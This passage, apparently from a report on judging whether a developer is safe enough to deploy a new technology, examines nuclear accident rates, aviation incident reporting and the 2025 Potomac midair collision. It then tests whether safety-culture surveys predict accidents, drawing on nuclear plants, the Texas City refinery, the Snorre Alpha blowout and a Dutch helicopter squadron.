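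The IAEA's advisers set a target for existing plants of at most one case of severe core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, per 10,000 reactor-years. By the zero-failure rule, confirming this would take 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, which 400 reactors would take 75 years to accumulate.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Much of the electrical equipment was in basements, and its loss cut off power for cooling and instruments. Leveson points out that the operators were highly trained, but the design left them unable to respond effectively.

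The world's power reactors had by then run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The best-known core-damage accidents were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

| Source of the figure | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| Calculation in WASH-1400, a 1975 US government study | 20,000 |
| IAEA advisers' target for existing plants | 10,000 |
| Record to 2011, with Fukushima as one accident | 4,800 |
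| Record to 2011, with Fukushima as three accidents | 2,900 |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so it makes sense to count three accidents when estimating how often a reactor melts down. But they are not three independent pieces of evidence, because the same tsunami caused all of them. A calculation that treats each reactor separately would miss the danger of one event causing several meltdowns.

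Published estimates differ by more than the choice between one and three can explain. Downer cites a range from one accident in 1,300 reactor-years to one in 3,600. The higher rate would mean about 11 accidents over 14,500 reactor-years, which would have to include less famous ones, such as the partial meltdown at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

Experts also dispute which reactors are relevant. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many in the nuclear industry argued that those designs were little guide to the safety of other plants. Downer answers that, if so, the years those designs ran without an accident are irrelevant too. A new design might have ten reactors that have each run for five years without core damage. If only their own record counts, those 50 reactor-years support a claim of no more than one accident in about 17 reactor-years.

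Even the whole record is too short to establish the true accident rate. If the rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more independent accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 4%. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with the 1975 calculation, although that study covered only American reactors. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be 18%, so reactors could still be meeting the IAEA advisers' target.

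### Starting without a record

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less well than people think. A developer of a new kind of system can copy aviation's audits, investigations and caution about changes, but has no earlier fleet's record to rely on.

The first jets show how much experience with a particular design can matter. By 1959 the industry had decades of experience with propeller aircraft, but its fatal accident rate was still several hundred times today's. The rate fell quickly over the next ten years, partly because investigators learned from fatal crashes.

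Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem. The brakes and steering may be familiar, but the software that replaces the driver has no comparable history.

Good practices can still help a new developer find faults before release and learn faster afterwards. The developer can also rely on some existing service experience by using components with long records in similar conditions, as airliner manufacturers did with military fly-by-wire controls. The remaining experience can only come from putting the new system into service.

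## Reporting and learning from incidents

Experience makes a system safer only if somebody notices what goes wrong, tells the people who can fix it, and checks that they did. Premise 5 of the argument for deployment assumes that a developer will do this before many people are harmed. American aviation has spent fifty years developing ways to do it, but these did not prevent a midair collision over Washington in January 2025, at a spot where air traffic controllers had been asking for changes since 2013.

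### From a report to a warning

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake a few weeks earlier. Those pilots told their company, but it had no means of warning other airlines (NASA, 2021). The crash prompted the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to Flying's *ASRS*. The system has collected voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others since April 1976.

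People who report an incident are often admitting a mistake, and the FAA can punish pilots who break its rules. The FAA pays for the incident reporting system but asked NASA to run it, because it recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules (AOPA, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA removes names before it shares a report. According to a 2017 NASA briefing, the FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years.

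The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which probably brings in many events that would otherwise stay secret. It works less well for dangers that involve no broken rule, because the pilot has no penalty to avoid.

The analysts who read ASRS reports were mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, with an average of more than 35 years in aviation (NASA, 2008). NASA required at least ten. Analysts look first for urgent hazards, then combine reports about the same event and add them to a public database. By September 2017, ASRS had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued about 6,350 alerts, or one for every 234 reports. An alert goes to somebody who can correct the problem, such as an airport or a manufacturer, but NASA can't order anyone to act on it.

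### Airline programmes and safety management

Airlines also have their own voluntary programmes, whose reports go more directly to people who can make changes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each report and can take corrective action. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington accident, explains that nobody may use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes or deliberate lies. In September 2010, NASA counted 149 of these programmes at 59 airlines, and many also sent their reports to ASRS. Controllers have a similar programme.

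In flight-data monitoring, airlines download data from aircraft recorders and search it for events such as collision warnings. This can detect events that people failed to notice or report honestly. On most airliners, collision warnings come from the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which issues traffic advisories when another aircraft is near and resolution advisories when the pilots should climb or descend. A US programme called ASIAS pools flight data with radar records and staff reports. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines.

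A safety management system is supposed to turn all this information into action. American airlines must have one, and the FAA also requires one for its own Air Traffic Organization, which runs the country's air traffic control. The system has four parts:

- a safety policy, which makes particular managers responsible;
- risk management, in which staff assess a hazard and choose a way to control it;
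- safety assurance, in which they check from data whether the control works;
- safety promotion, meaning training and communication.

Suppose several crews report that a new arrival route brings them too close to a hill. Risk management might mean raising the minimum altitude on that route. Safety assurance would then mean checking flight data for the next few months, because managers can't tell from the new instruction alone whether aircraft are flying higher.

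### What near misses can reveal

Learning from near misses should work because they are far more common than accidents. Imagine an airline with 100 near misses a year and one fatal accident every ten years. If every near miss has the same one-in-1,000 chance of becoming an accident, halving the near misses also halves the accident risk. The airline could see the improvement within a year, since chance alone usually moves a count of 100 by only about ten. Under the zero-failure rule, it would need 30 years without an accident to show from accidents alone that its accident rate had fallen.

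The calculation fails if near misses and accidents have different causes. Suppose 90 of the 100 near misses happen while aircraft are taxiing, and each has a one-in-9,000 chance of becoming a fatal accident. In the other ten, pilots nearly lose control in flight, and the chance is nine in 1,000. The airline still expects one fatal accident every ten years. If it eliminated every taxiing incident, its near misses would fall by 90% but its accident risk by only 10%. Managers who judged safety by the total number of near misses would expect a fatal accident every hundred years, when they should expect one about every eleven years.

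Some accidents may have no recognisable near misses. Before the Aloha Airlines accident, an engineer who found another small crack around a rivet would not have seen it as a near miss.

The number of reports depends on how willing people are to report as well as on how much goes wrong. If an airline has 100 near misses and staff report 30% of them, managers receive 30 reports. If near misses fall to 60 the next year and staff report 70%, managers receive 42, a 40% rise in reports despite a 40% fall in near misses. A regulator who punished the airline for the increase would discourage its staff from reporting.

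*Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) compared non-fatal incidents with passengers' risk of death at large US airlines. Airlines with more incidents tended to have lower death risks, the opposite of what we would expect if incidents were a good guide to an airline's danger. The safer airlines may have reported incidents more candidly, but fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can decide where a large airline ranks by death risk. The result is a good reason not to rank airlines by their incident counts, but incidents may still be useful for finding particular hazards, which is the main purpose of reporting systems.

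### Whether airlines learn

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines' accident rates fell more after earlier events with varied causes than after events with similar ones. They argue that varied problems make people search more deeply, while a run of similar ones invites a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. The benefit of varied causes appeared mainly at specialist airlines, while generalist airlines seemed to learn more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology.

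*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed accidents and near misses separately, using US data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. The study compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not produce these results.

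The last finding counts against premise 5, which requires people to learn from the less obvious near misses too. Both studies are observational, and some of the improvement after a bad period may be regression to the mean. An airline that has had an unusually high number of accidents will probably have fewer in the next period, whatever it does. This weakens the evidence that airlines learn, but it does not explain why they failed to improve after the less obvious near misses.

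### The collision over the Potomac

In January 2025, Route 4, a published helicopter route, followed the east bank of the Potomac River past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and passed under the approach to runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet there. A helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and closer if it strayed over the water. The route's design did not keep helicopters and airliners apart. Controllers usually relied on the helicopter's pilots to see the airliner and avoid it.

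On the evening of 29 January, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the river while American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was circling to land on runway 33. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was one of five airliners approaching in the dark. The instructor pilot replied that the crew could see it and asked to keep clear of it visually. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. Because of poor radio reception, the crew had missed the word "circling", which would have told them the jet was about to turn towards their route.

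About 20 seconds before the collision, an alert sounded in the tower. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The jet's TCAS had given a traffic advisory but issued no instruction to climb, because its designers had switched off resolution advisories below 900 feet to prevent false alarms. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people on board died.

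The helicopter was above its altitude limit partly because the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be. But the NTSB listed the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed the route too close to the approach, failed to review it regularly, and failed to act on data and recommendations about the danger.

### What the data contained

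After the accident, the NTSB gathered what the various reporting systems held about airliners and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Period | Events involving airliners and helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 among 520 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 among 172,518 |
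| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport, among 24 |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

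The 85 pilots' reports and the 85 closest encounters on radar are separate counts that happen to match. Airliners made 944,179 landings and takeoffs during the period of the radar count, or about 62 for each encounter in the wider category and 11,000 for each in the closer one. Many of the 15,214 encounters in the wider category were probably legal and uneventful, since pilots may have agreed to keep clear visually, which the radar data do not show.

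The 85 closest encounters are harder to dismiss. All of them ended safely, but by the zero-failure rule, that supports only a claim that at most about one in 29 such encounters ends in a collision. At 26 encounters a year, that limit would still allow nearly one collision a year.

Nobody was looking at these totals before the accident. Reports about helicopters made up about one in 190 of the pilots' reports and one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports, so a reader had to search for them. ASIAS had access to the radar data but did not actively monitor such encounters. It had compared collision risk across airports, but it combined all traffic at each airport, and Washington did not stand out.

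One obvious leading indicator was favourable. From February 2020 to February 2025, Washington had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. This may be partly because TCAS cannot issue them below 900 feet, where airliners crossed Route 4. About half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record the milder traffic advisories for monitoring. Flight-data monitoring was therefore weakest in the last seconds before landing, when the danger was greatest.

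The FAA also had an automatic system that searched radar data for risky encounters. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told Congress that it flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 (Homendy 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter crew that had agreed to avoid an airliner visually could pass very close to it without breaking one.

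### Who knew and who could act

Some controllers had identified this location as a hazard before the accident, when warnings in the data were harder to spot. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet there in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the runway 33 approach. Members told the NTSB that they raised the idea again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of security or the continuity of government. Investigators found no record of the requests or of any reply.

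In 2022 the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where Route 4 met the runway 33 approach. The controllers had chosen them by studying events flagged by the FAA's automatic system. The FAA's charting office rejected the hotspots because the term applied only to movements on the ground.

The reporting had worked up to this point. The people who understood the traffic best had identified the hazard and sent a proposed remedy to the organisation that could carry it out. The FAA also required managers to review helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce evidence that they had reviewed this one.

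In the Army, by contrast, the information never reached anyone. In the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data, but nobody had funded the programme. Homendy said that investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in the units and that pilots felt comfortable raising concerns, but the pilots' brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had only one full-time safety manager, who covered five battalions and could spend about half his time on flight safety.

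FAA staff filed reports but had mixed experiences afterwards. Controllers said they felt comfortable using their voluntary reporting programme, and the operations manager called the tower's safety culture "robust". But a former quality-control specialist at the tower told investigators that managers had discouraged some reports because they made the facility look bad, and had retaliated against her for raising concerns. The NTSB concluded that management had eroded safety culture across the Air Traffic Organization.

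Better communication could have helped. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision warning. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. PSA Airlines, which operated Flight 5342, reviewed its pilots' reports and its collision-warning (TCAS) data but had not identified an unusual collision risk at the airport. It could not see the FAA's radar data on close encounters.

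The case shows that a developer could have several reporting channels, little fear of punishment in some of its teams and large amounts of data, and still leave a known hazard in place for years. An assessor would learn more by choosing a few old reports of serious hazards and finding out what happened to each one than by checking for these features. The case does not show how often reporting systems fail, because successes are much harder to count. When a report leads to a correction that prevents a crash, there is no accident to investigate.

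### Checking that someone fixed the problem

On 11 March 2025, the NTSB called the arrangement at Washington "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and urged the FAA to keep helicopters off that part of Route 4 when runway 33 was in use. Three days later, the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing that stretch of the route. Controllers had sought this change for more than a decade before the FAA announced it, about six weeks after the collision.

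The wider corrections have been slower. The final investigation produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them for the FAA, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. It asks each recipient what action they have taken, decides whether the response is acceptable, and publishes its assessment.

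An earlier recommendation shows why an outside check is useful. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use those accidents as examples in training. The companies did so, but the FAA replied that it had given controllers other training, including a course on threat and error management that every current controller had completed by the end of 2017. The NTSB eventually obtained the course materials, found that they did not cover the lessons it had in mind, and closed the recommendation in 2023 as "unacceptable action". After the 2025 collision, investigators interviewed controllers from the Washington tower, and none recognised the term "threat and error management".

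Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that in September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 new recommendations unacceptable. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives position data about nearby aircraft and can warn pilots of a conflict. The NTSB found in a simulation that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. It had told the FAA in 2008 that leaving the equipment out of new rules would be a mistake.

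Congress has also been slow to settle the question. In July 2026, the House and Senate still had competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On 7 December, congressional leaders announced an agreement that would require the equipment by 2031 (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*). If the agreement becomes law and airlines meet the deadline, the equipment will be in place 23 years after the NTSB's warning.

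## Measuring safety culture and testing whether it predicts accidents

The operations manager and a former quality-control specialist at the Washington control tower gave opposite accounts of its safety culture, so an assessor who met only one of them could easily have been misled. Researchers try to avoid this problem by asking many people the same questions and averaging the answers. A regulator can use the average as evidence only if organisations that score well later have fewer accidents.

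### Questionnaires

The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980, using a 40-item questionnaire at 20 Israeli factories. Workers at the same factory tended to give similar answers, and factories with higher scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors thought effective.

In most later surveys, staff read a list of statements and mark how strongly they agree with each. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed a survey in which staff at American nuclear plants answered on a seven-point scale. One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Others were about whether people were afraid to report their own mistakes and whether the plant rewarded them for reporting safety problems.

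Suppose a technician answers 6, 5, 7 and 4 to the four statements about priorities. The technician's score for that topic is the average, 5.5, and the plant's score is the average across everyone who responded. A plant where everyone scores 5.6 therefore gets the same score as one where 80% of staff score 6.5 and the other 20% score 2. The second plant is much more worrying if the low scorers are the people who run the reactor at night.

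Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, used a different format with a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. For each of 28 items, respondents chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace. Each description corresponds to a rung on a ladder of maturity, from "pathological" to "generative". For learning from incidents, the worst description was that nothing changes after somebody writes a safety report, and the best was that people at all levels use the published reports in their daily work. The researchers shuffled the descriptions and tried to word them to avoid making the "right" answer obvious. The most common answer became the squadron's result.

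### Interviews, inspections and records

An interviewer can ask people what their opinions are based on. If a mechanic agrees that anyone may stop an unsafe job, the interviewer can ask when somebody last did so and how the supervisor reacted. A visitor to the workshop can also see whether mechanics follow the written procedure, although people tend to be more careful when watched.

Rolfsen, in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes a 2010 assessment of the Norwegian National Rail Administration that used both interviews and a questionnaire. The two methods gave different results, and Rolfsen concluded that a questionnaire alone was not enough. But interviews take longer, and comparing two companies is hard when different people did the interviews.

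The nuclear industry has lists of traits that assessors should look for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a list of nine traits in 2011, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that the commission encouraged plant owners to have a positive safety culture but did not require it. To measure safety culture using such a list, somebody also has to decide what would show that a plant has each trait.

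NRC inspectors measure some of the traits by counting inspection findings. For example, if a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector may attribute this to a wider weakness in how the plant controls its work. Four or more findings with the same attribution within a year can lead the NRC to raise a formal concern about the whole plant. This measure doesn't depend on what staff say about their employer.

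The psychologists Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie look for signs of culture in material that people produced for other reasons, such as customers' complaints, staff reviews on job websites and executives' public statements. This avoids the problem that staff can polish their answers when they are asked about culture directly. However, customers and former employees see only part of what goes on, and a young company may have little such material.

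### What the pooled studies show

Many studies have compared safety climate scores with injuries, and several research teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses. The results are reported as correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with better climate scores tended to have fewer injuries, and zero means no consistent relationship.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found that workers' knowledge and motivation were most closely related to how safely they behaved, followed closely by safety climate. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 people. They found that the most important job demand, such as physical hazards or complexity, varied by industry, but a supportive environment was important in all of them. A supportive environment is a broader idea than safety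 climate, so the result supports the general theory more than any particular questionnaire.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) sorted results by whether the survey or the injuries came first. Of the 53 results, 42 compared safety climate with injuries that had already happened. Sharon Clarke had made a similar distinction in a 2006 meta-analysis.

| Meta-analysis | Climate of | Order | Results pooled | Correlation with accidents or injuries |
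|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | Survey first | 6 | −0.35 |
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | Accidents first | 25 | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Mixed | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Survey first | 11 | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Injuries first | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | Injuries first | 32 | −0.16 |

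The order of the survey and the accidents matters because accidents also affect climate. People who have seen a colleague get hurt have good reason to think less of their managers' commitment to safety. A survey taken afterwards would then show a worse climate at the places with more accidents, even if climate did not cause them. Beus and colleagues argue that studies which survey climate after the accidents measure the effect of injuries on climate, although most of the researchers who ran them thought they were testing the effect of climate on injuries.

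Only the survey-first rows can be evidence that safety climate predicts injuries. Their two estimates differ, and the one from Beus and colleagues covers just 448 groups. Before they corrected for imprecise questionnaires, the average correlation was −0.22, with a plausible range of −0.37 to −0.07. They also estimated that the true correlation varies between settings, from −0.65 to +0.18, so a better climate might go with slightly more injuries at some workplaces.

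Staff's opinion of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and was the only survey topic for which Beus and colleagues could rule out a correlation of zero or above in nearly all settings. Questions about how dangerous the job is can inflate a survey's correlation with injuries, because firefighters will report more danger than librarians and also suffer more injuries, whatever their managers are like.

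In studies that ran the survey before counting injuries, the correlation between survey scores and injuries also weakened the longer the counting continued. These studies counted injuries for about nine months on average, but a regulator who approves a vehicle or an aircraft needs to know how its developer will behave for many years.

### Self-reported and recorded outcomes

Climate correlates more strongly with what people say about their own behaviour than with accidents. Morrow and colleagues' review of the meta-analyses gives correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with self-reported safe behaviour, compared with −0.22 to −0.39 for accidents and injuries. Part of the difference is probably due to the same person answering the questions about climate and behaviour. Someone who is loyal to the company, or in a good mood, may rate both the managers and their own hard-hat use favourably.

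Recorded injuries avoid that problem, but workers don't report every injury. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers may leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported because they fear being disciplined or losing a bonus. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research showing that under-reporting is also more common where the climate is poor. As with near misses, the records can then make a bad site look safer than a good one, so studies that use recorded injuries may underestimate how much climate matters.

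Researchers who followed the same workplaces over time have had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which climate affected people's motivation to work safely, and safe behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate, but climate did not predict that rate directly. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, surveyed manufacturing workers at the start of a safety initiative and again a year later. They found that a change in climate scores need not match the change in how safely people work, so a company that raises its score has not necessarily become safer.

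*Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018), the newest large meta-analysis of outcomes, compares general questionnaires with industry-specific ones. Newer studies of individual industries or countries often still measure climate and injuries at the same time, so they cannot separate the effect of climate on injuries from the effect of injuries on climate. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (Shabani, Moen and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 321 production workers at four sites in Tanzania.

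### A survey of America's nuclear plants

The injuries in these meta-analyses are mostly ordinary ones, such as falls and cuts. Morrow and colleagues studied whether culture also predicts how safely a whole plant operates. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that owns the survey data.

In the summer of 2010, the survey team invited 6,333 people, chosen at random, from 63 plant sites, about 100 from each. These sites made up 97% of those operating in the country. Nearly half of the people replied, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The researchers began with 110 statements and cut them to 60, which fell into nine groups, including management commitment, questioning attitude and training quality.

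The average score was 5.61 out of 7. Calculations from the published statistics show that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between sites, and most of the rest was among colleagues at the same site. With 46 respondents per site, that was enough to rank the sites in a fairly stable order, but the gaps between them were small. About two thirds of the sites would have averages within about 0.2 points of the overall average.

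Morrow and colleagues compared each site's score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. An asterisk marks correlations that would be unlikely if there were no relationship.

| Measure of performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations that staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
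| Inspection findings with a wider cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about identifying and solving problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Formal concerns about recurring causes | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
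| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Worker injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the correlations passed the test in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three passed in both years: unplanned shutdowns, findings about solving problems, and chemical impurities. If culture were unrelated to performance, we would expect about one of the 22 correlations to pass by chance. The measures overlap, so the results are weaker evidence than 13 independent successes would be, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

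The 2011 figures are more useful for prediction because some of the events counted in 2010 happened before the survey and could have affected the answers. But the 2011 figures could still reflect a lasting problem, such as worn-out equipment that made staff unhappy in 2010 and caused frequent shutdowns in both years. To find out whether the survey adds anything to a plant's existing record, researchers would have to compare sites that had performed equally well in 2010. Morrow and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they warn that their results cannot establish cause and effect.

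Some of the measures also depend on inspectors' judgement. An inspector who thinks a site has a poor culture may look harder for faults there and more readily attribute them to a wider weakness. Shutdowns, chemical impurities and lost production are better tests because they depend much less on the inspector's judgement.

Results for individual topics were less stable. Training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns in 2010, at −0.46, but it was only −0.09 a year later. Questioning attitude was more consistent, correlating with allegations at −0.41 and −0.48. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were nearly useless because almost everyone agreed with them.

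American plants had no severe core damage in those two years, and none of the eleven measures is a reactor accident. The study can therefore only show that culture is related to problems that are more common than accidents. It does not test whether those problems lead to meltdowns.

### How well a survey sorts good plants from bad

The correlation of −0.27 between the 2010 survey scores and the next year's shutdowns is typical of those in the table. To see what it means for decisions, we can assume that scores and shutdowns both follow a bell curve, though this is only roughly right because many plants have no shutdowns in a given year.

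Among 100 plants, about 29 of the 50 with the highest survey scores would also be in the half with fewer shutdowns, compared with 25 expected by chance. If a regulator wanted to find the ten plants with the most shutdowns and closed the ten with the lowest survey scores, it would catch about two of them. Even with a correlation of −0.45, the strongest in the table, it would catch only three.

The true correlation is also uncertain. With 63 sites, a result of −0.27 is compatible with anything from −0.02 to −0.49.

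A score in the top half is about 1.4 times as common among the better plants as among the worse ones. In the earlier Bayesian calculation for self-driving cars, evidence twice as common among good developers was worth 64 million miles of driving without a death, so a ratio of 1.4 would be worth about 32 million. That is useful, but well short of the 275 million miles the zero-failure rule requires. This estimate holds only if a survey could sort car developers by deaths as well as this one sorted nuclear plants by shutdowns, which nobody has tested.

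### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through a vent, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP set up an independent panel under the former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries. BP had worked hard to reduce personal injuries, and the injury rate had fallen. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken this fall for evidence that it also had process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks, under control.

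Injury rates mostly measure falls, cuts and strains. A refinery with ten such injuries a year might halve the number by providing better gloves and handrails, without making a tower any less likely to overflow. To prevent an overflow, the refinery needs working level gauges, alarms that operators trust, and enough experienced people on duty during a restart. A careful company might do both, but managers with a limited budget can improve the injury figures while postponing repairs to the equipment.

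In the nuclear survey, the culture score had no correlation with worker injuries in 2010, although it was related to shutdowns and human error. Injury rates and operating performance seem to be partly separate, even at the same plant. Beus and colleagues also found a weaker correlation with later injuries when studies counted only those serious enough for US employers to report (−0.08) than when they included minor ones (−0.24). The −0.08 figure comes from only two results covering 50 groups, so the difference may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that climate predicts serious harm better than minor harm.

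A survey can reveal workers' fear of a catastrophe if it includes questions about one. In late 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery asked the Telos Group, a consultancy, to survey staff about safety. Telos reported in January 2005 that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. The explosion came two months later. The staff's answers gave a better warning than the injury statistics, but managers did not act on them in time.

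The National Academies noted that inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster both found a deficient safety culture. Those findings cannot show how well culture predicts disasters, because nobody holds equally thorough inquiries at refineries and rigs that have not exploded, some of which may have cultures just as bad.

### Snorre Alpha

The Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha, in the North Sea, is a rare case where a safety culture survey from before an accident can be compared with the inquiries that followed it. Staff took part in the survey in 2003. On 28 November 2004, the operator, Statoil (now Equinor), lost control of a well, and a cloud of gas surrounded the platform.

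The gas did not ignite. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) describe how most of the crew left by helicopter while about 35 people stayed behind to regain control. Those who stayed broke several safety regulations to restore main power, and eventually stopped the flow by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well.

Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey with two investigations into the blowout. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe the relationship between the results as inverse, meaning that the investigators criticised what had looked good in the survey. A further study of the causes, summarised in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), found that the organisation was not open enough to objections and critical questions, planned unsystematically and understood risky operations poorly.

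One blowout does not prove that surveys are worthless, because with correlations as weak as those in the nuclear study, many accidents will happen at places with good scores. The platform may also have changed between the survey and the accident. Statoil had become the operator only in January 2003, and its own study criticised later changes that left people unsure who was responsible for what.

The investigators may have been wrong about the culture, too. They knew the well had blown out, which makes every ignored objection look important. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), which examines the use of the concept in Norwegian petroleum regulation, makes the related point that investigators who blame a poor culture may stop looking for other causes too soon. Still, the workers who filled in the survey had no obvious way to see some of the problems. A crew that has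 never watched a difficult well operation go wrong may honestly believe its planning is good.

### A second test with a shorter gap

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated Antonsen's comparison for the Dutch helicopter squadron. Thirty-one of its 76 members completed the ladder survey in September 2013. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The culture is unlikely to have changed much in those few weeks.

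The survey had rated the squadron near the top of the ladder for openness and awareness of personal limitations. But the co-pilot had noticed the light post and not mentioned it, because it seemed far enough away, and the pilot had decided to taxi straight on without discussing it with the crew. The co-pilot was also irritated by an argument over where to park. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the survey had little predictive value and, if anything, predicted the opposite of its findings.

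One accident is too little evidence for that conclusion. They had to match each of the investigators' findings to a rung of the ladder, and they put ordinary lapses of attention on the lowest one, although people in a very good squadron sometimes get distracted too. Showing that high scores predict accidents would require finding more accidents among high-scoring squadrons than among low-scoring ones.

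The survey did give one useful warning. The most common answer on learning from incidents, chosen by 39% of respondents, was that nothing changes after a safety report. Investigators later noted that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. An assessor who read that answer, and not just the overall results, would have had good reason to ask what the squadron had done since that collision.

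### When the score decides who may operate

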